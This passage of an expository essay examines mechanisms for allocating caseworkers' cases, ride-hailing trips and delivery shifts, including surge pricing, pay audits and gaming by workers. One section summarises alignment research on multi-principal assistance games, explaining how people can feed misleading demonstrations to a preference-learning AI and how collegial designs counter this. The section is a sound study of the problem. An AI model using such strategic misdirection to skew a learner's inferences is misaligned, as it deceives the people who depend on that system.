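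Interchangeable workers generally break convexity in this way, because each adds less once the other is there. Convexity is more plausible for specialists who need one another. *Improving Network Threat Detection by Knowledge Graph, Large Language Model, and Imbalanced Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to three cooperating language-model agents that look for attacks on a computer network. One agent maintains a graph of user activity, one estimates the likelihood of a threat, and one explains the findings to an analyst. Zhang and colleagues assume that the game is convex because, they argue, all three agents together detect more than any smaller group. This is not enough to establish convexity, since the partners in the last row of the table also earn more together than in any smaller group, yet no division of their earnings can keep them together. The researchers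 would have to measure the performance of each agent alone and of each pair, and then check that an agent never adds less as its team grows.

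## Child-welfare caseworkers: sharing out cases evenly

When a US county takes a child into care because of abuse or neglect, a supervisor gives the case to a caseworker, who looks for a foster home and keeps checking on the child there. The US had 368,530 children in foster care in 2022. Agencies often choose the caseworker by rotation, giving the next case to whoever has gone longest without a new one. Courts use the same method to assign judges, and some customer-service software automatically rotates support tickets among staff.

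### Why agencies rotate cases

Under federal guidance, supervisors should aim for "equitable caseloads", and rotation is an easy way to comply. Agencies also have few other ways to keep staff content. As Highsmith points out, their budgets are fixed, so they can't simply raise salaries, and they can't safely turn children away.

The survey that Highsmith cites, published by Julie Steen and Chris Stewart in 2026, covered 150 caseworkers and 65 supervisors. The respondents described eight principles for assigning cases, four of which aim at equal workloads. An office can rotate new cases, or it can equalise the number of open cases, the number of children or families, or the difficulty of the work. These rules can conflict. A caseworker who closes cases quickly gets as many new ones as her colleagues under rotation, but more than they do if the office equalises open cases.

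Rotation ignores the child's age, the family's language, the distance to their home and the caseworker's own history. Some supervisors in the survey allowed for these things informally. Years after a baby on one caseworker's caseload died, their manager still asked before assigning them a case with a baby. But because rotation also ignores skill, it spares experienced workers the overload that the survey found in offices that matched cases to skill.

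Rotation also leaves workers with cases they would rather exchange. If Rosa prefers Spanish-speaking families and Tom prefers English-speaking ones, rotation will eventually give each of them some of both. They could gain from a swap even if both preferred the same kind of case, as long as one of them would give up more of the other kind to get it. Highsmith proved that the chance of rotation leaving at least one such swap approaches 100% as the period gets longer.

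### The Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism

Highsmith's replacement for rotation is a simulated market in which workers buy chances of receiving future cases. It has four steps.

1. At the start of a period, such as a quarter, each worker reports how much she values each type of case. The agency supplies a forecast of how many cases of each type will arrive.
2. A program gives each worker a budget of artificial money and sets a price for the chance of receiving each type of case at each date.
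3. The program works out what each worker would buy. It adjusts the prices until workers want exactly the chances available, and it adjusts the budgets until everyone can expect the same workload.
4. When a case arrives, the program picks a worker at random, using the chances that each one bought.

Earlier markets of this kind typically gave everyone the same amount of money, but this one adjusts budgets. Equal budgets are fair in one sense but can produce unequal workloads. Suppose an office expects ten nearby cases and ten distant ones. Rosa values a nearby case at 3 and a distant one at 1, while Tom values them at 2 and 1. A nearby case costs 2 tokens and a distant one costs 1.

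| | Rosa's budget | Tom's budget | Rosa's expected cases | Tom's expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 15 | 15 | 7.5 nearby | 2.5 nearby, 10 distant |
| Adjusted budgets | 20 | 10 | 10 nearby | 10 distant |

Rosa spends all her tokens on nearby cases because they give her more value per token. Tom gets the same value per token from either kind of case, so he takes whatever is left. With equal budgets, he would end up with 12.5 cases and Rosa with 7.5. Moving 5 tokens from Tom to Rosa gives each of them 10 cases.

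The model assumes that every case is worth having, so workers would always be willing to take one more. This is odd for such demanding work, but it matters less when every worker has to take the same number of cases.

The change leaves Tom worse off. Under rotation he could expect five cases of each kind, worth 15 to him, but now he gets ten distant ones, worth 10. Rosa's total rises from 20 to 30. Highsmith acknowledges that the mechanism does not make every worker better off than rotation does. In this example, Tom and Rosa could both gain compared with rotation if, from their rotation caseloads, Tom gave Rosa two nearby cases in return for five distant ones. But he would then have 13 cases and she would have 7, which the balance requirement does not allow.

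### Short-run imbalance and the reward for lying

Highsmith proved that although a lottery decides who gets each case, the final assignment is efficient, meaning that no reshuffling of the cases that arrived could help one worker without harming another. In particular, no two workers would both want to swap. If the lottery could give Rosa a distant case and Tom a nearby one when both would prefer the reverse, they would have gained by trading some of their chances beforehand, and that trade would already have taken place in the market.

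This leaves some imbalance in the short run, because no mechanism can guarantee both an efficient assignment and equal workloads at the end of every period. Highsmith shows that the expected deviation from an equal share is at most the square root of the average number of cases per worker. The median US caseworker handles 55 cases a year, or 13.75 a quarter, so the limit is about 3.7 cases a quarter, or 27 per cent of her quarterly caseload. Over a year, the limit would be about 7.4 cases but only 13 per cent of her caseload, because random differences partly cancel out.

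A worker can also gain by lying. If Tom claimed that a nearby case was worth 4 to him, the program would give him all ten nearby cases and leave Rosa with the distant ones. By his true values, his total would double from 10 to 20. A better design could not remove this problem entirely, because the impossibility result rules out having efficiency, long-run balance and strategyproofness together. Efficiency requires the mechanism to send nearby cases to whoever seems to want them most relative to distant ones, and balance prevents it from offsetting that advantage by giving that person more cases.

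Any two of the three properties are compatible. An office could choose one worker at random to do everything, which is efficient in this model and gives nobody a reason to lie. It could give each new case to the worker with the lightest total so far, which is balanced and strategyproof but ignores preferences. Highsmith's mechanism is efficient and balanced in the long run.

Highsmith argues that workers' lying about their preferences matters less in large offices. If there are many workers with varied tastes and many types of case, nearly everyone can get nearly all their cases from their favourite types, so they gain little by exaggerating. Highsmith proved that the chance that a worker can gain more than any fixed amount by lying shrinks to zero as the office grows. The proof assumes that all cases count equally towards the workload, that no type of case dominates, and that the number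 of types does not grow faster than the number of workers.

In simulations, Highsmith measured how far honest workers fell short of their best possible balanced assignment, as a share of the gap between their best and worst balanced assignments. This shortfall is an upper limit on what they could gain by lying. It fell from about 21 per cent with 4 workers to 5 per cent with 60 when the number of case types grew more slowly than the number of workers. But when some cases counted for more than others, the limit could exceed 50 per cent and did not fall as the office grew. A high limit does not prove that workers can gain by lying, but it means that offices that balance workloads by difficulty cannot assume the possible gain is small just because they have many workers.

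In the simulations, the average worker's gain over rotation was generally at least a quarter of the same gap. Children may not benefit, though, because caseworkers may prefer the cases that need less effort, not the ones they handle well. Highsmith proposes that an agency check this before changing anything, by asking its workers to rank the types of case and comparing their rankings with their past results. With about twenty simulated workers and six types of case, this method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall about 90 per cent of the time, even when workers' preferences were only weakly related to their abilities.

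### Putting the accuracy of decisions first

In *Mechanism Reform*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024) studied the earlier stage, when an investigator decides whether a child should go into foster care. They aimed to improve these decisions without making any investigator worse off than under rotation. The revised version, *Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), uses records of 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators in Michigan between 2008 and 2016.

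An investigator can err by removing a child who would have been safe at home (a false positive) or by leaving a child at home who then suffers maltreatment (a false negative). The researchers counted a new investigation within six months as a sign of maltreatment, which is a rough measure because some abuse goes unreported. False positives are harder to count because nobody can observe what would have happened if a removed child had stayed at home.

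Rotation itself offers a way round this difficulty. Let $P_j$ be the share of children that investigator $j$ removes, $FN_j$ the share that $j$ wrongly leaves at home, and $S$ the share who would suffer maltreatment if they all stayed at home. The investigator correctly removes $S-FN_j$, so the share removed unnecessarily is

$$FP_j=P_j-(S-FN_j)=P_j+FN_j-S.$$

Nobody knows $S$ exactly, but rotation gives investigators in the same office a similar mix of cases, so $S$ cancels out in comparisons between them. Suppose one investigator removes 2 per cent of children and wrongly leaves 9 per cent at home, while a colleague removes 3 per cent and wrongly leaves 8 per cent. Each investigator's figures add up to 11, so both have the same false positive rate, and the colleague's extra removals were justified. The researchers left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports because Michigan offices do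 not rotate those.

They then used a machine-learning model to predict the risk of further maltreatment and classed the top quarter of cases as high-risk. Some investigators were relatively better at high-risk cases and others at low-risk ones, so an office could reduce errors by letting them specialise. But high-risk cases are harder on the investigators who handle them. Those with an above-median share of such cases had a 54 per cent higher risk of leaving the job. In a survey, investigators said they would on average trade one high-risk case for 3.6 low-risk ones, but their answers varied widely.

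### Personal exchange rates

Baron and colleagues start by giving every investigator an equal share of both kinds of case. Each investigator then receives two personal exchange rates, one for taking on more high-risk cases and one for giving them up. They can use either rate or keep the equal share.

Suppose the equal share is 20 high-risk and 60 low-risk cases. Dana is good at high-risk cases, so the office lets her drop four low-risk cases for each high-risk one she adds, but she has to take six low-risk cases for each high-risk one she gives up. Lee is better at low-risk cases, so he has to take only four for each high-risk case he gives up, but he can drop only two for each high-risk case he adds. If a high-risk case is as much work as three low-risk ones for Dana and five for Lee, they both gain when Lee trades high-risk cases for Dana's low-risk ones. If it were as much work as five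 for Dana, she would keep the equal share.

This approach avoids what happened to the experienced caseworkers in Steen and Stewart's survey. Dana's skill earns her better terms for taking difficult cases, but she can refuse them. She also has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the office sets the exchange rates before she answers and a false answer could only lead it to make a trade she doesn't want. The office may have to limit the number of trades so that someone handles every case, but it can't push anyone below the equal share.

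These guarantees hold exactly only if the office knows all the cases in advance. In practice, it has to forecast the total and set each investigator a target for each kind of case. It then gives each new case to the investigator who has received the smallest fraction of their target. Forecasting errors can leave someone slightly worse off than under rotation or create a small reward for lying, but both effects shrink over longer periods.

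The researchers simulated this system with preferences drawn from their survey. They used half of each investigator's cases to estimate performance and the other half to test the new assignments.

| Change compared with an equal split | New mechanism | If the office knew everyone's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | −13.9% | −39.2% |
| False negatives | −1.5% | −4.3% |
| Foster care placements | −2.6% | −6.6% |
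| Combined cost of errors | −5.9% | −16.7% |

About two-thirds of the possible improvement is lost because investigators' preferences are private. An office could achieve more of the improvement by ignoring preferences and giving everyone the same total number of cases, but 27 per cent of investigators would then be at least 10 per cent worse off. Those who were good at high-risk cases and found them especially burdensome would lose the most. Under the new mechanism, 26 per cent of investigators gained at least 10 per cent, and nobody lost more than the equivalent of ten low-risk cases, compared with an average workload of 562.

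The combined measure of error depends on a weight that the researchers had to choose. They counted a case of missed maltreatment (a false negative) as a quarter as bad as an unnecessary removal (a false positive), so the allocator could allow up to four more missed cases to avoid one unnecessary removal. They inferred this ratio from practice in Michigan, where investigators removed 3.2 per cent of children, although 16.4 per cent of those left at home faced a new investigation within six months. This suggests that the agency is more reluctant to remove a child wrongly than to miss maltreatment. The ranking of investigators changed little when the researchers halved or doubled the weight. Both kinds of error also fell in the simulation, so the main result did not depend on trading one for the other.

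Baron and colleagues avoided a second such choice by making investigators' welfare a constraint rather than another weighted goal. They considered a weighted sum but thought that choosing the weights would be politically fraught for a child-protection agency. In *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025) instead put financial analysts' preferences into the objective, alongside the completion of urgent tasks.

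Their approach makes caseloads unequal. If Dana and Lee make ten trades, Dana ends up with 50 cases and Lee with 110. Both prefer this to the equal split, but their colleagues see only the totals. Some swaps that workers would like also don't happen, because the exchange rates are set to make decisions more accurate rather than to satisfy workers' preferences. Highsmith's mechanism makes those swaps and keeps caseloads equal in the long run, but workers can sometimes gain by lying, a worker like Tom can end up worse off than before, and it may or may not help children. The better replacement for rotation therefore depends on whether an agency worries more about visible inequality between its staff or about the errors they make.

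### Learning preferences from behaviour

In both designs, workers state their preferences. An allocator could instead infer preferences from what workers do, such as which cases they volunteer for or which hours they choose. Much research on AI alignment takes this approach because people often find it hard to state their goals correctly. In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person whose goals it does not know, and learns about those goals by observing what the person does. The person has every reason to act in ways that reveal them, since both have the same goal.

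This changes when the machine serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that watches several people act, infers what each wants and tries to maximise their total satisfaction. Each person cares only about their own satisfaction, so each may gain by misleading the machine.

Suppose a scheduling program watches how many evening visits Dana and Lee make each month and plans to assign both of them the average. Dana would like four and Lee would like two. If they act naturally, the program will settle on three. But if Dana makes six visits during the trial, the average rises to four, which is exactly what she wants. Lee can respond by making none, which brings the average back to three, and the program now has a false picture of both of them. With $N$ people, person $i$ gets their ideal number $a_i$ by showing the program

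$$d_i = N a_i-\sum_{j\ne i} d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is what each of the others shows it. The best thing to show therefore depends on what everyone else does.

A better way of combining the evidence cannot solve this in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which covers any procedure that turns people's choices into a collective outcome. If everyone has a choice that is best for them whatever the others do, a procedure without randomness must either give one person control or allow only two possible outcomes. A procedure with randomness can only be a lottery over procedures with similar defects. The result applies when people care little about the demonstration itself compared with what the machine does afterwards.

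To see how such manipulation might work, the researchers simulated two people who each showed a robot a route across a small grid. The robot used a standard method to infer a single set of goals from both routes. When the two people had similar goals, the second did best by taking the route she preferred. When their goals differed, she could do better by taking another route that pulled the robot's estimate towards her goals. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading route for a widely used family of learning methods. The difficulty of the calculation therefore offers little protection against manipulation, especially if people have software to help them.

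### Making demonstrations count

The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Let $\beta$ be the importance of the demonstration relative to the machine's later action. Person $i$ then tries to maximise

$$\beta\,R_i(\text{own demonstration})+R_i(\text{machine's later action}),$$

where $R_i$ measures how much $i$ likes each. Take a single choice whose value to each person is a whole number between 0 and $M$. Choosing anything but a favourite option during the demonstration costs at least $\beta$, and influencing the machine can gain at most $M$. If $\beta$ is greater than $M$, honesty is the best policy whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements collegial.

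Smaller stakes also give people less reason to vote strategically. In a vote among three people with three options, a voter has some reason to be strategic under a third of all possible preferences if voting has no direct consequences. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also receives the option they vote for and cares about it as much as about the group's result.

The remedy works better when the casework allocator's learning period is long. If Dana has to make six evening visits a month for one month to get the schedule she wants for three years, exaggerating is only a small burden. It would be a much larger one if the trial lasted a year. The remedy also assumes that pretending is unpleasant. A caseworker who works slowly on cases she dislikes, so that the allocator will stop sending them, may find the slower pace comfortable.

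Honest behaviour can also reveal too little. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 compared with 0.6, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the machine share control with the people it is learning from. The machine lets people choose in turn but carries out a choice only if that person has not made it before. To keep benefiting, people then have to move to their second and third preferences, which shows the machine where a compromise might lie. The guarantee is still loose, because in the worst case the best option could be better than the machine's choice by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

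Baron and colleagues' system also learns from behaviour, using past decisions to judge investigators' skill, so an investigator might handle high-risk cases badly in order to get fewer of them. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are distributed, nearly all investigators who report their preferences honestly would lose by performing slightly worse on the kind of case they specialise in, because better performance brings better exchange rates. An investigator who also lied about her preferences might still gain, but she would first have to work through a less suitable caseload. The researchers suggest using an investigator's answers about her preferences only to set exchange rates in other offices, so that nobody can improve their own terms by lying.

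## Ride-hailing drivers: prices that make it worth accepting the trip

Software at a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft picks a nearby driver for each request and offers a payment. The driver can refuse the trip, whereas a caseworker usually has to take the case she gets. Drivers also decide when to log in and where to wait. The software can therefore carry out its plan only if its prices make the trips worth taking.

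When an area has more requests than free drivers, the companies raise prices there, which they call surge pricing. Higher fares deter some passengers, and higher pay attracts drivers. But the software counts only drivers who are logged in, so drivers can push up the price by logging off. This has the same effect as a misreport because it gives the allocator a false figure for supply.

### How drivers hold out for better trips

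*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes several common tactics among drivers. Many apps at the time hid the destination until pick-up, so experienced drivers phoned passengers to ask where they were going and cancelled trips that weren't worthwhile. Drivers just outside a surge area declined local trips and drove into it with the app off. Others went offline shortly before a sports match ended because they expected prices to rise. According to research publicised by the University of Warwick, some drivers on shared rides accepted the first passenger and then logged off to avoid a detour for a second.

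These tactics can shift the burden to others. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) point out in *Driver Surge Pricing* that the trips strategic drivers refuse go disproportionately to other drivers. Ma and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers in which men earned 7 per cent more per hour than women. Skill at choosing which rides to cancel contributed to the gap, as did driving speed, experience, and where and when people drove.

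The best-known case of drivers acting together took place at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, in 2019. A local television report, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, described a car park that filled with 120 to 150 waiting drivers. Several times a night they turned off their apps for a minute or two, then turned them back on once the fare was high enough. One driver said they knew when the planes landed and logged off five minutes before (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). Lyft said it could remove drivers who did this. An Uber spokesperson told Gizmodo that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

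The drivers' own accounts are good evidence that they tried this, but weaker evidence of how much they gained. The Warwick research, based on interviews with drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum, is less direct. One forum user wrote "Guys stay logged off until surge" and claimed that this happened every week, but the post shows only that someone called for a log-off, not that anyone joined in. Maria Figueroa, a labour researcher at Cornell University, told Salon (2019) that drivers could trigger a surge this way, but that it was hard to prove they were doing it deliberately.

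### Why a multiplier rewards refusal

A driver acting alone can also gain by refusing trips. Surge pricing originally multiplied a driver's ordinary pay. Suppose a surge doubles a driver's pay from 50 cents to 1 dollar a minute and will last another ten minutes. The rate at the start of a trip applies to the whole trip, even if the surge ends on the way. The app offers her a ten-minute trip, but she expects a 40-minute trip to come up if she waits five minutes.

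If she takes the short trip, she earns 10 dollars, and the surge is over when the trip ends. She then earns another 17.50 dollars from 35 minutes of ordinary work. If she refuses the short trip and waits, she earns 40 dollars over the same 45 minutes.

Suppose the company replaces the multiplier with a flat bonus of $12.50 for any trip that starts during the surge. One short trip and one long trip still cost the company $50 in total, but the driver's best choice changes.

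| Driver's earnings over 45 minutes | Accept the short trip | Wait for the long trip |
|---|---|---|
| Pay doubles during the surge | $27.50 | $40.00 |
| Flat bonus of $12.50 | $35.00 | $32.50 |

With the flat bonus, the driver gains only 2.50 by accepting, which is the five minutes of ordinary pay she would lose by refusing. The size of the bonus doesn't affect this difference, because she gets one bonus either way.

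With the multiplier, refusing can make sense even if the long trip is uncertain. If no long trip comes up and she does 40 minutes of ordinary work instead, she earns 20 dollars. She therefore earns more on average by waiting whenever the chance of a long trip is above 37.5 per cent.

A flat bonus has the opposite weakness when a surge lasts for hours. If a driver can get a short trip after each five-minute wait, she can refuse a 40-minute trip that pays 32.50 and earn 52.50 from three ten-minute trips in 45 minutes.

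### Garg and Nazerzadeh's model

Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California, and his analysis with Garg informed Uber's switch from multipliers to flat bonuses. They model one driver who wants to maximize her long-run hourly earnings. The market switches at random between an ordinary state (1) and a surge (2). Requests also arrive at random, and a trip of length $\tau$ pays $w_i(\tau)$ if it starts in state $i$. The driver knows how the market behaves, sees the length of each trip in advance and can refuse it without penalty. A payment rule passes their test if she earns most by accepting every trip.

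In a market that never changes, a constant rate per minute makes every trip worth accepting. A driver who held out for long trips would spend more time on each trip, but she would lose as much time waiting for them. The company can add a flat payment to each trip without giving drivers a reason to decline some, if the payment is no more than a driver would earn by driving for as long as the average wait. In the example that limit would be 2.50, so a bonus of 12.50 is safe only because the surge is short.

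Once there are surges, the driver's hourly earnings are

$$R=\mu_1R_1+\mu_2R_2,$$

where $R_i$ is her hourly rate in state $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the share of her time that she spends waiting in that state or on trips that began in it. Her choice of trips affects the shares as well as the rates. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that under a multiplier she may do best to refuse short trips during a surge, because each one could use up her last chance of a long trip at the higher rate. In ordinary periods, she may do best to refuse long trips, which could make her miss the next surge.

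Their solution adds a second payment to the rate per minute:

$$w_i(\tau)=m_i\tau+z_i\,q_{i\to j}(\tau).$$

Here $m_i$ and $z_i$ are constants that the company sets, and $q_{i\to j}(\tau)$ is the probability that the market will be in the other state when the trip ends. If the market leaves a surge at rate $\lambda_{2\to1}$ and enters one at rate $\lambda_{1\to2}$, this probability for a surge trip is

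$$q_{2\to1}(\tau)=\frac{\lambda_{2\to1}}{\lambda_{1\to2}+\lambda_{2\to1}}\left[1-e^{-(\lambda_{1\to2}+\lambda_{2\to1})\tau}\right].$$

If surges last 15 minutes on average and ordinary periods last an hour, the probability is 45 per cent for a ten-minute trip, 65 per cent for a 20-minute trip and 77 per cent for a 40-minute trip, and it never exceeds 80 per cent. The second payment therefore rises quickly with trip length and then levels off, so a flat bonus approximates it well except for very short trips. Like a VCG payment, the second payment depends on the value of the alternative, which here is the surge earnings the driver may miss during the trip.

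Getting drivers to accept trips is harder in ordinary periods. If surges pay far more than ordinary work, drivers will decline trips to wait for a surge, however ordinary pay is divided between short and long trips.

Garg and Nazerzadeh tested the flat bonus on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit company in Texas, over about eight weeks in 2017. They matched each driver who accepted a trip with another available driver nearby and compared what the two earned in the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplier, drivers often would have earned more by refusing short trips, even in a strong surge. The researchers then recalculated drivers' pay using flat bonuses that cost the same overall. In strong surges, this raised the value of short trips by about $15 an hour. The calculation assumes drivers would have taken the same trips under the new rule, so it shows that the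 incentive improved but not how drivers would have responded.

### Prices that depend on place and time

Garg and Nazerzadeh's model leaves out location, which matters because a trip to a quiet suburb may leave the driver without a passenger for the way back. Ma and colleagues looked for prices that account for where a trip starts and ends and for future demand.

The paper's main example is set ten minutes before a Super Bowl ends. A system that considers only current requests sends the drivers at the stadium away on cheap trips just before the crowd comes out. The total value to passengers minus the drivers' costs is then at most 25, while the best plan achieves more than 200. One of the drivers would earn at most 5 by accepting her assigned trip and 25 by staying at the stadium. Staying also raises the total, because she picks up a passenger who wanted the ride more, so her refusal partly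 corrects the system's mistake.

In the mechanism that Ma and colleagues propose, the allocator plans ahead and has drivers wait at the stadium or drive there. To set prices, it works out $\Phi_{a,t}$, the amount that one more driver at place $a$ and time $t$ would add to the total. A trip from $a$ to $b$ that costs the driver $c$ and ends at time $t'$ has the price

$$p=\Phi_{a,t}-\Phi_{b,t'}+c.$$

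Suppose another driver at the stadium would add 70 in value when the game ends. A trip to a distant district costs the driver 20 and ends when her shift does, so another driver there would add nothing. The price is $70-0+20=90$. A trip to a nearer district costs her 10 but leaves her without work for the last part of her shift, which costs her another 5, so another driver there would add −5. The price is $70-(-5)+10=85$. She earns 70 after costs on either trip, so she has no reason to decline one and wait for the other.

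If a driver ignores an instruction, the allocator makes a new plan without punishing her. Ma and colleagues proved that each driver does best to follow instructions at every point, as long as the others do too. Drivers who are free at the same place and time can expect the same earnings from then on, so they have no reason to envy each other. The outcome is also in the core, meaning that no group of drivers and passengers could do better by arranging rides among themselves.

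The condition that the other drivers also obey is unavoidable. Suppose the best plan keeps one driver at place B, where a passenger would pay 8, and another at place A, where two passengers want rides and the one willing to pay less would pay 5. If the second driver goes to B by mistake, the two drivers there share at most 8, so equal treatment gives each no more than 4. The first driver would do better to go to A, where the price must be at least 5, so her best choice depends on what the other driver does. Ma and colleagues used this case to prove that no mechanism can make obedience each driver's best choice whatever the others do while also always producing the best plan, balancing its budget, avoiding envy and charging passengers no more than a ride is worth to them.

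The mechanism pays each driver what a second driver in her position would add. The VCG approach would instead pay her what the group would lose without her, which is at least as much, but drivers could then sometimes gain by not following their assignments. With the lower payment, drivers earn little when there are many of them, because one more would add almost nothing.

The proofs assume that the platform and the drivers know all the requests and all the drivers' positions throughout the planning period. They also assume that every driver has the same cost for the same trip, has no preferred area and stays until the end of the period. If some drivers want to finish near home, suitable prices may not exist. The log-offs at Reagan National would not work against a platform with this much information, because it would count the drivers in the car park whether or not their apps were on. Real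 platforms lack such complete information. Neither pair of proofs about accepting trips covers drivers who refuse trips as a group.

Ma and colleagues tested the mechanism only in simulations. They simulated 1,000 random versions of the end of a sports event for each level of demand. The mechanism produced a higher total value than the short-sighted system, and fares from the stadium were similar before and after the game ended. In a simulated rush hour, trips from downtown to a residential area almost always cost riders only a base payment for the extra trouble of carrying a passenger. Drivers still had reason to accept these trips because more commuters were waiting at the other end.

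### Audits of drivers' pay

A mechanism can give drivers good reason to accept every trip and still pay them badly. Garg and Nazerzadeh note that cutting all payments by the same proportion doesn't change which trips a driver should accept. In their model, a profit-maximising company pays drivers only enough to keep them from leaving, and sets their pay separately from passengers' fares.

Uber adopted this separation in Britain in 2023. It had previously paid drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20 and later 25 per cent. Under the new system, called dynamic pricing, its share varies from trip to trip. Drivers can't see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them from asking passengers about it.

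*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects using data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The University of Oxford team worked with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data. The hourly figures below compare the years before and after the change. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel.

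| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

Hourly pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting counts as work and by 3 per cent if it doesn't, so most of the drop came from longer waits. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, so it has little reason to shorten the waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before.

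Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25 per cent, but its share was larger on expensive trips. If a company keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share per trip is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 per cent. This helps explain why the amount Uber kept for each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

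Drivers' experience also became a poor guide to pay. The researchers trained statistical models to predict the pay for each trip from more than 60 features, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips in 2023. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on trips in 2024, which suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new pattern.

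The 258 drivers were volunteers signed up with a campaign group, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. Binns and colleagues also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting times from the effects of changes in demand or in the number of drivers. When the press had earlier reported that Uber sometimes kept as much as 47 per cent of a fare, a spokesman replied that this was not so when averaged over a week, and that the company's share had been stable for years. The unchanged average in the study supports his account, but Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, which the average does not show.

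Audits in the United States are smaller. *FairFare* (2025) covers 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Customers paid 24.71 dollars on average, and drivers received 13.60, or 55 per cent, plus 2.82 in tips. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. In 2026, Len Sherman of Columbia University calculated that Uber's share had passed 50 per cent (Mark, 2026, *Uber now keeps about half the fare in a lot of cities*), but the 50,000 trips he analysed came from only three drivers. Uber attributes its rising share to insurance costs (Chemello, 2026, *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*).

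Another dispute is whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. On an earnings call, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described the aim as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange brought a claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 European drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The group alleges that Uber unlawfully uses profiles of drivers to set pay and allocate work. The claimants estimate that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, according to Richardson (2026) in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Uber rejects the allegations. It says it doesn't adjust offers to an individual's behaviour or use a driver's record of accepting and refusing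 trips to personalise pay, and that drivers see the pay and destination before they decide.

If pay did depend on that record, drivers would have a new reason to refuse trips. Suppose a driver would do a trip for £8 and the app offers £9. She would gain £1 by accepting, but if the company then offered her 50p less for each of the next ten trips, she would lose £5. Some drivers worry instead that refusing trips will bring them fewer offers. One told Binns and colleagues that when offers stopped coming after two refusals, it was natural to wonder whether the system was ignoring you, and to accept the next trip whether it suited you or not.

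## Delivery riders: rankings, court rulings and European law

Some ride-hailing drivers suspect that they get fewer offers if they refuse trips. Deliveroo's booking system for meal delivery riders in Italy included a similar penalty until November 2020. Riders who missed booked shifts could have to wait while others chose their shifts first. Three unions sued the company, and on 31 December 2020 a judge in Bologna found that ranking riders this way discriminated against those who had missed work for reasons such as illness or a strike.

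### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Riders booked their sessions at the start of each week. According to Fava's *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo utilizzato* (2021), some could book from 11:00, others from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00. A rider's booking time depended on two indices, one for reliability and one for working at peak times. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm*, a rider's reliability index fell if they failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours before it began.

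Such a rule is useful to a delivery company because someone else can take a session that a rider cancels two days ahead, but meals go cold when a rider doesn't turn up.

Suppose Luca and Sara each earn €280 a week from four weekend evening sessions at €40 and six weekday lunch sessions at €20. Their reliability is the share of sessions in the past two weeks that they worked or cancelled in time, and riders need 95 per cent to book at 11:00. One week, both miss two lunches without giving notice, Luca because he wants to watch football and Sara because she has a fever.

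Both now have a reliability of 90 per cent and have to book at 17:00, by which time the weekend evenings are taken. They work ten lunches a week instead, for €200, until the missed sessions drop out of the record two weeks later. The demotion costs each of them €160, four times what they lost by missing the lunches. The second index could make the demotion last longer, because by the time their reliability is back to 100 per cent, neither has worked a weekend evening for two weeks. If that keeps them in the 17:00 group, they still can't book the weekend evenings they would need to work to leave it.

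The same rule applies to both riders, but Luca knew when the match was and could have avoided the penalty by cancelling in time. Sara could have avoided it only by cycling with a fever. A rider who joins a strike could give 24 hours' notice, but the company could then give her session to someone else, which would defeat the purpose of the strike.

### The Bologna ruling

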